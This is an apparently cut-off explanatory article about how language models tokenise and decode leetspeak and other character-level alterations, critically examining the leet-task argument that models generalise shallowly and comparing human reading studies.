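# How language models read leetspeak and other character-level changes to text

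## Character substitution and how a language model receives it

Leetspeak replaces letters with digits or symbols that resemble them, such as 4 for A and 3 for E. Replacing only the E's turns "The last train leaves at nine" into "Th3 last train l3av3s at nin3". Replacing the A's and I's as well gives "Th3 l4st tr41n l34v3s 4t n1n3", and replacing every letter that has a customary digit gives "7h3 1457 7r41n 134v35 47 n1n3". People who read English can usually read the milder versions with little effort. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have often decoded such text less well as more letters were replaced. One argument is that their nonsensical answers to heavily altered text are evidence that they generalise only shallowly. Judging that argument requires knowing what a model receives when somebody types "7h3 1457 7r41n", which differs a good deal from what appears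 on the screen.

People mistype, and software that converts scanned pages into text misreads characters, sometimes producing leetspeak by accident. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) lists O misread as 0 and I misread as 1 among the errors typical of scanned text. Other people alter words on purpose. *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2023) describes how users disguise keywords in their posts to get them past automatic screening, a practice that became more pronounced during the COVID-19 pandemic. A model that searches old documents, answers customers or screens posts has to cope with both accidental and deliberate changes.

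### Kinds of altered text

A character-level perturbation changes single characters of a text but leaves the intended words the same. The basic operations are substituting one character for another, inserting one, deleting one and swapping two. In *NL-Augmenter*, Dhole, Gangal and colleagues (2021) collected 117 automatic transformations of text, some on characters and others on words or whole sentences. They observed that people can almost always still identify the meaning, while models may have a much harder time. The same operation can come about in different ways, which affects what information a reader can use to recover the intended words.

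| Kind of change | "language" becomes | What links the new form to the old |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike digits (leetspeak) | l4ngu4g3 | The digit resembles a letter |
| Look-alike letters (scanning error) | langnage | An n resembles an upside-down u |
| Homoglyphs | lаnguаge | Each а is Cyrillic: same shape, different code |
| Typing slip | lamguage | M lies beside N on the keyboard |
| Swapped or scrambled letters | langauge, lgnaauge | The same letters in another order |
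| Deletion | languge | The remaining letters keep their order |
| Inserted characters | l.a.n.g.u.a.g.e | Every original letter is still there |
| Cipher | odqjxdjh | A rule: each letter moves three places along the alphabet |

Leetspeak and scanning errors both swap characters that look alike, and some pairs, such as O and 0, occur in both. But scanning errors more often replace letters with other letters, and they can change the number of letters. The list of confusable characters in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), for example, pairs m with rn, d with cl and w with vv. *When VLMs Trust Context* (2026), a test of models that read text in images, sorts the edits in 781 images into eight groups, with separate groups for look-alike letters (151 images) and look-alike digits or symbols (61 images). The models silently replaced the printed spelling with the conventional one in about 42 percent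 of readings for look-alike letters but only 28 percent for digits, perhaps because a digit in the middle of a word is harder to overlook.

A homoglyph is a character that looks like another but has a different code. People don't notice a Cyrillic а in an English word, but a computer receives a different character. Both people and computers can detect the substitutions in leetspeak. Typos replace a letter with one near it on the keyboard, such as a, w, d or x in place of s, so the shape of the wrong letter doesn't help identify the intended one.

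Inserted characters deserve more care than they usually get, because the reader should drop an inserted digit, like the 4 in "l4anguage", but translate a substituted one, like the 4 in "l4nguage". *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models compressed to use less memory, separates the two cases, with one perturbation that scatters stray digits and punctuation through a text and another for leetspeak.

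A cipher also substitutes characters, but by an arbitrary rule. It might replace an l with an o, though the two look nothing alike. A person without the key must work it out from letter frequencies or from a word they have already identified, while a leetspeak reader can recognize the original letters from the shapes of their replacements. The difference between ciphers and leetspeak is much smaller for a program that doesn't receive those shapes.

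### The leet table

Leetspeak dates back to the bulletin boards of the 1980s, computers that people dialled into by telephone to exchange files and messages. "Leet" is short for "elite", a status that gave some users access to restricted folders and chat rooms. Huertas-García and colleagues report one account in which early hackers replaced letters so that keyword searches would not find their material. According to another account, users of the boards wanted to avoid censorship. Huertas-García and colleagues also report a claim that the name comes from 31337, the port number through which a hacking program called Back Orifice gave access to Windows computers. That program appeared only in 1998, so it seems more likely that the port number came from the slang. Players of online games later adopted the style, with spellings such as "n00bz" and "pwn3d", and some people use it in passwords.

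No authority fixes the substitutions. *Broken-Token* (2025) uses a compact set that most readers of leetspeak would recognise:

| Letter | A | B | E | G | I | L | O | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 4 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 7 |

The table maps nine letters to eight digits, so a digit can't always be converted back to a single letter. The digit 1 can stand for I or L, so "m411" could be "mail" or "mall". "Fail" and "fall" also share a spelling, as do "tail" and "tall". The intended word can be determined only from the rest of the sentence.

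The ambiguity grows across substitution tables because they pair letters with different digits. *When VLMs Trust Context* pairs g with 9, b with 6 and a with 0, so a 6 may mean G in one text and B in another. Letter case probably explains part of the disagreement. A 4 looks somewhat like a capital A but hardly like a lowercase a, which is closer to a 0. Someone reading "l4ngu4g3" goes from the 4 to a capital A, then to the lowercase a that the word requires. Fuller versions of leetspeak also build letters from several symbols, such as four slashes for M, which changes the number of characters.

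### From text to token numbers

A language model computes with numbers, so a fixed program called a tokeniser first cuts text into tokens and converts them to numbers. A token is usually a word or a piece of one. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) gives the example "tiktoken is great!", which is split into "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". The space before a word is part of that word's token. The common words "is" and "great" stay whole, while the rare word "tiktoken" is split into three tokens.

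Before training a model, developers run a learning algorithm over a large body of text to build its vocabulary of tokens. The usual algorithm, byte-pair encoding, starts from the smallest units and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new one, until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the later GPT-4o has about 200,000. A frequent misspelling can get its own token. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a tokeniser trained on web pages full of "teh" is more likely to have a token for it than one trained on edited prose.

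Once the vocabulary is complete, every new text goes through the same steps.

1. Some tokenisers normalise the text, which means that they replace certain characters with standard ones. The tokeniser of XGLM, a multilingual model, converts circled and full-width letters into plain ones. GPT-2's tokeniser skips this step. Standard normalisation leaves a 4 alone in any case, since in ordinary text a 4 is a 4.
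2. The tokeniser cuts the text into stretches by a fixed rule, a step called pre-tokenisation. GPT-2's rule cuts at spaces and wherever letters, digits and punctuation meet.
3. Within each stretch the tokeniser applies its merges in the order in which the algorithm learned them. A merge never reaches across a cut.
4. The tokeniser replaces each resulting token with its number in the vocabulary.
5. The model uses that number to look up a row in its embedding table, which holds one list of numbers, or vector, for every token. Training has set the values in these vectors, and all further computation starts from them.

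The vocabulary V maps each token string s to an integer between 0 and |V| − 1, and the model receives the row E[V(s)] of its embedding table E. The only other information the model receives about the token is its position in the sequence.

The *gpt2 tokenizer* page in the documentation for Keras, a software library, contains a toy set of merges small enough to follow by hand. It has five rules for the word "quick" with a space before it: join the space to q, u to i, c to k, ui to ck, and the space-and-q to uick. After the fifth rule, the whole word is one token, with the number 5. In "qu1ck", the digit blocks three of the five merges. The first and third rules still work, but the second fails because there is no i beside the u, and the fourth and fifth fail because they need its result. This leaves the word in four pieces: the space-and-q, u, 1, and ck.

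### What happens to "l4ngu4g3"

GPT-2's tokeniser makes a good real example, since several other developers reused it for their own models. The word "language" consists of letters only, so pre-tokenisation leaves it in one stretch, and the merges join all eight letters into a single token. In "l4ngu4g3" the rule makes a cut at every meeting of a letter and a digit:

| Text | Stretches after pre-tokenisation | Tokens |
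|---|---|---|
| language | language | 1 |
| l4nguage | l, 4, nguage | at least 3 |
| l4ngu4ge | l, 4, ngu, 4, ge | at least 5 |
| l4ngu4g3 | l, 4, ngu, 4, g, 3 | at least 6 |

The counts are minimums because the merges may leave a stretch such as "ngu" in more than one piece. GPT-4o's tokeniser makes the same cuts.

None of the six pieces has much to do with the word "language". The token for a lone g also occurs in recipes, where it means grams, and the token for 4 occurs in prices, dates and scores. Leetspeak does more damage at this stage than a typing error of the same size. Altıntaş and colleagues show that GPT-2 reads "doctor" as one token and "doctro" as two, doct and ro, the first of which still contains most of the word. Swapping two letters leaves an unbroken run of letters for the tokenizer to merge, whereas a digit in the middle of a word adds two boundaries that merges cannot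 cross.

GPT-2's border rule prevents any token from containing both letters and digits, so "n00b" can never become a single token, however often people write it, though a frequent misspelling such as "teh" can. The tokenisers of BLOOM and XGLM have no such rule and can in principle learn mixed tokens. The effect of leetspeak on the input therefore depends partly on how a tokeniser's developers chose to handle numbers.

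Tokenisers treat a word written entirely in digits as a number. In the heaviest version of the train sentence, "last" becomes "1457". GPT-4's rule splits long numbers into groups of three digits, so "1457" becomes 145 and 7, and "1337" (leetspeak for "leet") becomes 133 and 7. The tokenisers of Qwen-3 and Gemma-2 separate all four digits. Either way, the model receives the same tokens as for the year 1457, and only the neighbouring words can indicate that a word belongs there.

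Token numbers also don't reflect similarities in spelling, because each number is just a position in the vocabulary list. Ollama, a distributor of openly available models, publishes the vocabulary file of Google's Gemma 4, in which the fragment "ang" is number 698 and the word "from" is 699. Even changing the capitalisation can replace most of a sentence's numbers. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) shows how Gemma-2's tokeniser encodes "This is a string, or is it?" with normal and irregular capitalisation. The normal version produces ten numbers and the irregular one fourteen. Apart from the marker that opens every text, the two lists share only the tokens for "a", "or" and the punctuation.

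A person reading "l4ngu4g3" can see that 4 has a slanted stroke and a crossbar, as A does. A text-only model receives a number for 4, and neither that number nor the way the tokeniser assigned it reflects the resemblance. The model must learn any connection between 4 and A from its training, for instance from text in which people wrote leetspeak or explained it. Many current models also accept pictures, but typed text still usually reaches them as tokens. Substitution also tends to split words into smaller tokens, and *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that accuracy generally declined with finer tokens even when the text itself was unaltered. Models that take in single bytes or images of text avoid some of these difficulties.

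### Measuring alteration and recovery

Severity is the share of characters or words in a text that have been changed. The train sentence has 30 characters, counting spaces and the full stop.

| Version | Characters changed | Severity by characters | Severity by words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Th3 last train l3av3s at nin3. | 4 | 13% | 50% |
| Th3 l4st tr41n l34v3s 4t n1n3. | 10 | 33% | 100% |
| 7h3 1457 7r41n 134v35 47 n1n3. | 18 | 60% | 100% |

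The second and third versions are equally severe when measured by words, although the third is clearly harder to read. Excluding spaces and punctuation from the count would raise the character figures to 17, 42 and 75 percent. Severity figures can therefore be compared only between studies that count the same way.

Many experiments instead set the probability of a substitution. In *Pixel-KWS* (2026), a study of systems that detect a typed keyword in recorded speech, each letter that has a substitute changes with probability p, independently of the others. If a share e of all characters has a substitute, the expected severity is p × e. Even at p = 1, the study's eight leetspeak substitutions change only 42 percent of characters, while its ten homoglyph substitutions change 67 percent. Severity also depends on which leetspeak table is used. The study's table changes nine of the twenty characters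 in its example, "the bridge is closed", while the compact table above would change twelve.

Recovery means restoring the original word or sentence from its altered form. Exact match, the stricter of the two usual scores, counts an answer as correct only if the whole word or sentence is correct, which is harder to achieve in longer texts. A model that gets each word right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, would recover about 74 percent of six-word sentences and about 36 percent of twenty-word ones.

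Normalised edit distance measures how close a wrong answer is to the original. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the answer into the original, divided by the length of the original. Suppose a model receives the heaviest version of the train sentence and answers "The last train leaves at noon." Exact match is 0. Three substitutions turn "noon" into "nine", so the normalised edit distance is 3/30, or 0.10. If the model had answered "The last train leaves at 9.", exact match would still be 0, but the distance would be 4/30, or about 0.13. The second answer scores worse even though it gives the right time and the first would make a traveller hours late.

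The distance can also pass 1 if an answer is much longer than the original. *Pixel-TTS* (2026) reports a word error rate, the same kind of ratio counted in words, of nearly 120 percent for a speech system given text full of homoglyphs, because the transcripts of its speech contained many extra words. Some researchers keep the distance from passing 1 by dividing by the length of the longer text. A model can get a low distance without recovering anything. If it just copied the mildest version of the train sentence, with its four 3s still in place, it would score 0.13, the same as the model that read everything correctly and wrote "9".

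## The leet task and the argument built on it

In the leet task, people and language models try to decode sentences in which numbers systematically replace letters. Leivada, Marcus and colleagues (2025) designed it in *A Sentence is Worth a Thousand Pictures* to test whether models can use knowledge of the world to make sense of altered text. The team includes the linguists Evelina Leivada and Elliot Murphy, the psychologist Fritz Günther, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long criticised the idea that larger language models will reach human-like intelligence. The argument that models generalise only shallowly starts from the team's result.

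### From an essay to an experiment

Marcus, Leivada and Murphy (2023) first posted the work in July 2023 as a theoretical analysis. They asked whether a language model can teach scientists anything about human language or is just a powerful tool, like a pocket calculator, which gets sums right but doesn't explain how children learn to add. They also identified abilities that they thought models still lacked. The revised version of September 2024 added the leet task and a fourth author, Günther, so the other three had taken their position before this test gave them any data. Developers have long since replaced the models tested.

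Leivada and colleagues report that humans "excel" in the task, whereas models "struggle". They first wrote that this confirmed their hypothesis, but in the journal version they write that the results are "in line with" it. The weaker wording is safer because a hypothesis can correctly predict a failure and still be wrong about its cause. A model might also fail because its tokeniser breaks leetspeak into unhelpful pieces, or because it has seen too little leetspeak.

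The article's subtitle is a mild example of leetspeak: "Can Large Language Models Understand Hum4n L4ngu4ge and the W0rld behind W0rds?" Five of its 79 characters are substituted digits, a severity of about 6 percent by characters and 33 percent by words. A reader hardly needs the leet table to decode it, since "Language" appears in its normal spelling four words before "L4ngu4ge". When digits replace every letter that has a customary substitute, the reader has far fewer intact words to use as context.

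### Grounding and top-down feedback

The leet task is meant to test whether models can "see the bigger picture" through top-down feedback from higher levels of processing. Reading is partly a bottom-up process, in which a reader identifies strokes, then letters, then words, then the meaning of the sentence. With top-down feedback, the reader's expectations about the word, the sentence and the situation also help identify the letters.

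In "The judge set b411 at ten thousand dollars", each 1 could stand for "i" or "l", so "b411" could be "baii", "bail", "bali" or "ball". A reader who knows English words can rule out "baii". The grammar requires a noun, but "bail", "ball" and the island of Bali are all nouns. Only someone who knows what judges do can be confident that the word is "bail".

According to the paper, feedback of this kind "requires grounding in previous expectations and past world experience". Grounding is what connects a word to the thing it stands for. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* (2025) describes grounded cognition as research into how concepts get their meaning through modalities such as sight, touch and movement. A concept can depend on the situation, on constant features of the environment such as gravity, and on a person's body, so being left-handed might shape it. *Language writ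 large* (2025) holds that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, which lets people connect words with things in the world. On that view, someone who has bitten into a lemon knows something about the word "lemon" that a model can't get from reading recipes.

The paper argues that top-down feedback requires grounding and that models have no grounded cognition, so they can't use the feedback. It infers that they "solely rely on fixed associations between represented words and word vectors". Its hypothesis is therefore that leetspeak should be very damaging, because the vectors for the fragments of "l4ngu4g3" don't carry what the model has learned about "language".

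The starting vectors are fixed, but a language model's later layers revise each one based on the tokens before it, which is how the model can distinguish a river bank from a savings bank. The hypothesis holds only if this revision cannot serve the same function as top-down feedback.

It is also debatable how much of the relevant knowledge has to come from experience. Most people have never watched a judge set bail. They know about it from newspapers and films, and a model can learn from newspapers too. The authors could reply that people understand newspapers only because they have handled money and know what it is like to be unable to leave a place. The leet task can't easily settle this dispute, because a reader with either sort of knowledge would choose "bail".

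Most leetspeak can be decoded without knowledge of the world. A short program could convert each digit using the compact leet table, try both letters for every 1 and look up the results in a dictionary. It would have to guess at "b411", but it would get many sentences right. So when a model fails on words with only one possible reading, a lack of grounding is not enough to explain why.

Other researchers have questioned the broader emphasis on grounding. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Pavlick (2023) argued that it was premature to dismiss models as accounts of human language on this basis, and that the debate should focus on their internal representations and algorithms. In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) replaced the content words of English texts with random nonsense, so that "the start of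 the story" became "the ghybe of the swuint". Models could often produce something close to the original. The nonsense words contain no look-alike characters to decode, so the models must have inferred the original words from the surrounding structure, which looks much like top-down feedback.

### Why the authors doubt that scaling will help

Scaling means building larger models and training them on more text with more computing power. The paper argues that the missing abilities "require solutions that go beyond increased system scaling". Its hypothesis is that models lack these abilities because text alone gives them no contact with the world. If so, more text will not supply that contact.

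*Language in vivo vs. in silico* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2025), which shares two authors with the leet paper, examines model size more directly. It asked three older chatbots, Bard, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, to judge whether sentences were grammatical, and collected 1,200 judgments. It puts the models' sizes at 137 billion, 175 billion and 1.5 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. ChatGPT-4 did best, with 80 percent of its judgments correct, compared with 76 percent for 80 people. But it beat the people only on grammatical sentences, and it was more likely than they were to change its answer when asked again (12.5 percent against 9.6 percent).

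Dentella and colleagues thought it "possible but unlikely" that scaling alone would remove such differences. They noted that children and models learn from different evidence, and cited the poverty of the stimulus, linguists' term for the observation that children master rules that the speech they hear seems too sparse to teach. They also thought that models invent things because they have no access to what words refer to. The three models differ in much besides size, so they provide little evidence for a forecast about scaling, though the researchers' reasons don't depend only on the scores.

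Leivada (2025) made a stronger claim in a short article about a companion study, writing that the anchoring of words in real-world conditions "cannot emerge as a side product of statistical inference". If that is right, no amount of scaling can produce it, whereas "possible but unlikely" is a prediction that a better model could overturn.

All four authors returned to the subject with two others in Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*. They tested o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. The model correctly counted the r's in "strawberry" but did badly on many questions about grammar. In one of these, as in the leet task, the researchers kept a rule and changed the material so that familiarity with the usual words would help less. They started from the grammatical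 sentence "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which means that dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs. They replaced the dogs with an invented word, "glart", which could be a noun for a group of alien creatures or a verb meaning "to please", and added one "glarts" too many at the end. The model accepted the result as grammatical.

Murphy and colleagues concluded that models would not reach human-like handling of sentence structure "simply through more compute". They suggested building in features that they attribute to the human mind, such as variables that can stand for any word and explicit groupings of words into phrases. One way to do this would be to combine neural networks with symbolic rules. They acknowledged that they had no human scores for direct comparison. This is a real gap for a claim about human-like ability, because some people might have failed the task too.

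### The argument in five premises

The leet task appeared in a theme issue of *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* on world models, the internal models of their surroundings that animals, people and perhaps machines use. Safron, Levin and Klimaj, who introduce the issue, describe a recurring question about whether the impressive abilities of AI systems come mainly from "statistical surface regularities". The argument about shallow generalisation gives one answer. A model copes with mild leetspeak because it resembles text from its training, and fails on heavy leetspeak because it never learned the rule that turns the digits back into letters. Written out in full, the argument runs:

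1. People stay near ceiling even when digits replace many of the letters.
2. Models decode less and less as severity rises.
3. The way in which text reaches a model does not by itself explain the fall.
4. The task is unfamiliar enough to test whether a model has a rule, and not just whether it remembers examples.
5. Nonsensical answers are what a system without the rule would give.

Therefore, language models generalise shallowly.

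This conclusion differs from the paper's, which is about grounding. The dictionary program described above has no grounding, but it has the rule and applies it to any word in its dictionary. A model could likewise lack grounding and still generalise well on this task.

**People stay near ceiling (1).** This is close to the paper's statement that humans excel. The argument also needs people to do well on the same sentences that the models fail on, because otherwise the heaviest versions might be too hard for anyone. The result also depends on who the people are and how long they have. A player of online games who can study a sentence for a minute has a large advantage over someone who has never seen leetspeak and gets three seconds.

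**Performance falls as severity rises (2).** The paper's summary that models "struggle" supports part of this premise, but it doesn't show that they do worse as severity rises. This matters because a model that failed equally at every severity might just have misunderstood the instructions, while one that decodes lightly altered sentences has evidently understood them.

Even so, a decline in the exact-match score would be evidence of shallow generalisation only if the model got worse at restoring each digit as the number of substitutions grew. A model that restored each digit correctly 98 percent of the time, independently of the others and however many there were, would recover the whole train sentence about 92 percent of the time with 4 substitutions, 82 percent with 10 and 70 percent with 18. Its score would fall even though it applied the rule equally well in all three versions, so only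 a steeper fall would support the argument.

**The form of the input does not explain the fall (3).** A text-only model can't see the character shapes that help people read leetspeak. Many people who could read the heavy version of the train sentence on a page would get lost if they heard it over the telephone ("seven, h, three, one, four, five, seven"), but nobody would conclude that they didn't know the rule.

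The authors' hypothesis doesn't depend on this premise in the same way. If a model fails because "l4ngu4g3" no longer leads to the vector for "language", that is roughly what they predicted for a system that relies on fixed associations between words and vectors, so they can count trouble with tokens as part of the deficit. Someone who cites the same failure as evidence of shallow generalisation has to rule out that trouble, or at least show that it accounts for only some of the errors.

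**The task tests a rule and not memory (4).** The authors' summary doesn't state this premise directly; the closest it comes is calling the leet task "novel". But a novel task can use old material, and people were writing leetspeak decades before anyone trained a chatbot. For the argument to work, the altered sentences must be new to the model, but the model must have had a chance to learn the rule, either in training or from the instructions. A model that has seen the sentences before may succeed from memory, while the failure of a model that has never seen the rule shows ignorance of the rule and little about how the model generalises.

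**A system without the rule would give nonsense (5).** This premise needs separate evidence, because the fact that models "struggle" doesn't show what their wrong answers look like. Given the heavy train sentence, a model might leave "1457" unchanged, get one word wrong, or write a fluent sentence about something else. The argument relies mostly on the last kind of answer, which seems to show that the model was producing likely text without decoding anything.

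The argument also relies on an unstated premise, that a model with the rule would seldom write nonsense. Suppose someone initially thinks a model is equally likely to have the rule or lack it, and that models without the rule write nonsense 90 percent of the time. If models with the rule did so only 5 percent of the time, one nonsensical answer would raise the probability that the model lacks the rule from 50 percent to 95 percent. If they did so 60 percent of the time, perhaps because they lose their place in long strings of digits, the probability would rise only to 60 percent.

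The last step of the argument goes from leetspeak to generalisation as a whole, and Leivada's later work shows why that step needs its own defence. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2026) gave six models a version of the wug test, which involves producing the correct forms of invented words (one wug, two wugs). Across Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish, the models extended the rules to unseen words about as accurately as people. They did better in languages with more speakers and more text online, and the researchers concluded that the models' performance resembles human competence "only superficially". But the models still applied rules to unfamiliar words, and anyone who takes failures on leetspeak as evidence about generalisation as a whole has to explain why that result should count for less.

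## How well people read altered text, and how models compare

The argument's first premise requires that people read heavily altered text with near-perfect accuracy, but whether they do depends on the task and how researchers score it. Readers recognise a moderately altered word almost as fast as a normal one, even with no sentence around it, and they can restore nearly all the characters of a badly damaged sentence. But people who had to identify single altered words got about a third of them wrong, and GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, did better.

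### Leetspeak in a twentieth of a second

In *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5* (2008), Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras tested leetspeak on Spanish students who had never learned it. They used masked priming, a way to measure what readers take in from a word before they become aware of it. Each trial showed a row of hash marks, then a first word (the prime) for 50 milliseconds, then a second word (the target), which covered the prime and stayed on the screen. The students pressed one button if the target was a Spanish word and another if it wasn't. None of them reported noticing a prime, but a prime could still speed up their answers if it had helped them start to recognize the target.

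The targets had six to eight letters, and in the leet primes digits replaced at least three of them (4 for A, 3 for E, 1 for I and 5 for S). Prime and target were both in capitals, so some of the benefit might have come from overlapping shapes on the screen. *Visual similarity effects on masked priming* (Kinoshita, Robidoux and colleagues, 2013) addressed this by testing 37 students in Australia with lowercase English targets, in which an "a" hardly resembles a 4.

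| Prime | Spanish example | Average response | English example | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | MATERIAL | 558 ms | ABANDON | 504 ms |
| Look-alike digits | M4T3R14L | 563 ms | 484NDON | 509 ms |
| Other digits | M6T2R76L | 599 ms | 676NDON | 530 ms |
| Look-alike letters | – | – | HRHNDON | 519 ms |
| Other letters | MOTURUOL | 607 ms | DWDNDON | 527 ms |
| Unrelated word | – | – | PRODUCT | 557 ms |

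In both languages, responses were 5 milliseconds slower after the leet prime than after the word itself, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Digits that looked nothing like the missing letters slowed the Spanish students by 41 milliseconds and the Australian students by 26. The Spanish figures come from the second of two experiments, which had 24 students. In the first, which had 28, the effects were smaller but in the same direction.

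These students had no sentence to guide them and no time to work anything out, and the Spanish students had no practice with leetspeak. Reading it therefore seems to be largely automatic. The experiments don't show that the students could have named M4T3R14L, because the intact word always followed. Perea and colleagues suspected that the effect would weaken if several digits stood in a row or made up the whole word, as in "1457" for "last". The prime 484NDON opens with three digits, so readers can perhaps cope with a short run, but the English average also includes words with scattered digits. Neither team tested words with no letters left.

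The leet task treats leetspeak as a test of top-down feedback. Perea and colleagues suggested that feedback lets digits pass for letters, but they meant feedback from stored words to the shapes on the page, which requires no knowledge of the world. Even that role is disputed. In a later experiment by Perea's group, digits helped people match strings of letters (V35Z3D before VESZED), but letters didn't help them match strings of digits (9ES7E2 before 935732). The group took this as a sign that feedback is available only for letters. Kinoshita and Lagoutaris (2010), in *Priming by NUMB3R5 Does Not Involve Top-Down Feedback*, explained the difference more simply, by the difficulty of keeping six random digits in mind. The difference disappeared with strings of four, and six random letters such as OIAUEQ behaved like six digits. Single letters also showed as much leet priming as three-letter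 words, although a single letter has no surrounding word to supply feedback.

Kinoshita and colleagues propose instead that readers weigh the evidence for each character they consider possible. Suppose the shape 4 fits the digit 4 ten times as well as it fits A, and fits A ten times as well as all other letters together. A reader who thought every character equally likely beforehand would give A a probability of about 9 percent. A reader who expects a word considers only letters, which raises the probability of A to about 91 percent. That reader has no reason to rule out H, because it is also a letter. This would also explain why H was a poor stand-in for A, even though the students found look-alike letters and digits equally hard to tell from the originals when they saw them one at a time.

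Look-alike letters may still help a little when only one letter changes. *Are letter identity and letter order encoding functionally separable* (Marcet, Ros-García and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 Spanish speakers, who took 593 milliseconds to respond after NEUTRAL, 601 after NEVTRAL and 608 after NEZTRAL. The 8-millisecond difference between NEUTRAL and NEVTRAL was reliable, so even a good look-alike slows responses slightly.

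If people can decode simple leetspeak without feedback, they find it easy mainly because they can see the characters. Their success is then only weak evidence that they use knowledge of the world, except with words like "b411", which can be read in several ways.

### What simple leetspeak leaves intact

Simple leetspeak mostly replaces vowels. "L4ngu4g3" keeps all four of its consonants, and the middle version of the train sentence ("Th3 l4st tr41n l34v3s 4t n1n3") changes ten vowels and no consonants. Readers identify written words mainly by their consonants. *ChatGPT Relies More Heavily on Consonants Than on Vowels to Recognize Words* (Toro, 2026) reviews masked priming experiments in which primes that kept a word's consonants helped readers recognize it about as much as the word itself did, while primes that kept only the vowels had no reliable effect.

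Toro then looked for the same preference in ChatGPT. In June and July 2024, 22 people, each using a new account, asked GPT-4o which of two invented words was more similar to a real one. For "natural", the choices were "nateral", which changes a vowel, and "nalural", which changes a consonant. The model chose the word with its consonants intact in 76.1 percent of trials for 100 English words and 72.2 percent for 100 Spanish words. Toro suggests that the model learned from text that consonants do more to distinguish one word from another, but leaves open the possibility that the preference comes from how the tokeniser divides words.

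UPF (2026), the Barcelona university where Toro works, described the result as similar to how humans identify words. But Toro tested no people, and judging which invented word looks more similar is a different and easier task than recovering a word. The finding does make it plausible that both people and models would read "l4st" more easily than "1457", which keeps none of the consonants.

Consonants can't fully explain how people read these words, however. The students in Perea and colleagues' second experiment took 36 milliseconds longer to respond after the prime M6T2R76L than after M4T3R14L, which has the same consonants, so they must have used the shapes of the digits as well.

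### The cost in reading time

People can read altered text accurately but with a good deal of effort, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. A well-known internet meme claims that people can easily read words with jumbled letters as long as the first and last letters stay in place. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, a research institute in Cambridge, gives a counterexample that follows this rule but is still hard to read: "the Citonogin and Brian Scenecis Uint".

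Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, measured how much a milder change hinders reading. They recorded the eye movements of 30 students reading 80 sentences in which about 40 percent of the words had two neighbouring letters swapped.

| Position of the swap | Example | Words per minute | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | – |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% |
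| End of the word | problme | 189 | 26% |
| Beginning of the word | rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

The students answered comprehension questions with high accuracy, but half of them said there were a few words they hadn't understood. The researchers swapped letters only in content words of more than four letters, so the slowdown would probably have been greater if they had altered every word. Readers don't always notice the slowdown, and according to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, they often don't notice the misspellings either.

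Replacing letters impairs reading much more than swapping them. Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which people took twice as long to read text when similar-looking letters replaced those inside words ("pncblem" for "problem"). They took two and a half times as long when similar-looking letters replaced those at the beginning ("qroblem"), and four times as long when the new first letters looked nothing like the old ones ("fyoblem"). Comprehension also suffered, except when the replaced letters were inside the word and the new ones had a similar shape.

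Leetspeak may well slow readers less than these letter substitutions, because a reader can tell that a 4 isn't meant as a number. But we can't tell from the priming experiments how long it takes to read a whole page of leetspeak, because the five milliseconds they measured is the extra time readers needed for an intact word after a glimpse of its leet version.

### How a score makes or unmakes a ceiling

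In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) asked six university employees and students, all with native or near-native English, to read altered sentences and type the originals. A program had replaced each character with a probability that ranged from 20 to 80 percent, using three sets of replacements. The easy set contained letters with a mark added above or below, such as ĉ for c. Another contained characters with the same official description as the original, such as accented versions of the same letter, along with a few that look quite different. The hardest contained characters whose images resemble the original's, so an h might become a b, and it also included replacements for digits and punctuation.

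Even with 80 percent of characters at risk of replacement, people recovered at least 93 percent of them on average in every condition. This seems to support the first premise strongly, although the same people reproduced only 72.5 percent of the unaltered sentences exactly, because they misspelled words or typed the wrong kind of quotation mark. With the easy replacements they got 75 percent of sentences exactly right, slightly more than with no replacements, probably because the sentences differed in how easy they were to type without mistakes.

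These scores conflict less than they seem to, because a single wrong character makes a whole sentence count as wrong. If errors fell independently in a 60-character sentence, a person who copied 99.5 percent of characters correctly would produce a perfect sentence only about 74 percent of the time. At 93 percent of characters, about 1 percent of sentences would be perfect. The true shares would be higher because real errors cluster, since a person who misreads a word usually gets several of its letters wrong. Still, scoring by character could suggest that people are nearly perfect at reading heavily altered text, while scoring by whole sentence could suggest that they can't reliably copy plain English.

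A model that restored 72 percent of leet sentences exactly might therefore seem much worse than people, even though it did about as well as people do at copying. Researchers can avoid this mistake by scoring people and models the same way and including some unaltered text to measure ordinary slips.

Some errors are also unavoidable. In one of the sentences, a shutdown affects 3,000 workers, but the altered version says 3,080. Even a skilled and knowledgeable reader couldn't tell that the 8 had been a 0. Because of changes like this, the highest possible score on such a test may be well below 100 percent.

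### People and models on the same words

The most detailed comparison of people and models comes from Moffett and Dhingra (2025), in *Close or Cloze*. A cloze test asks people to fill in a missing word from its context. The researchers wanted to know how often models can find a word that is *close* to the altered spelling, without a sentence from which to guess it. They took 7,911 English words, most of them common, and altered each one repeatedly in nine ways, which produced 325,724 different spellings. The nine kinds of attack, as researchers call deliberate alterations, fall into three classes:

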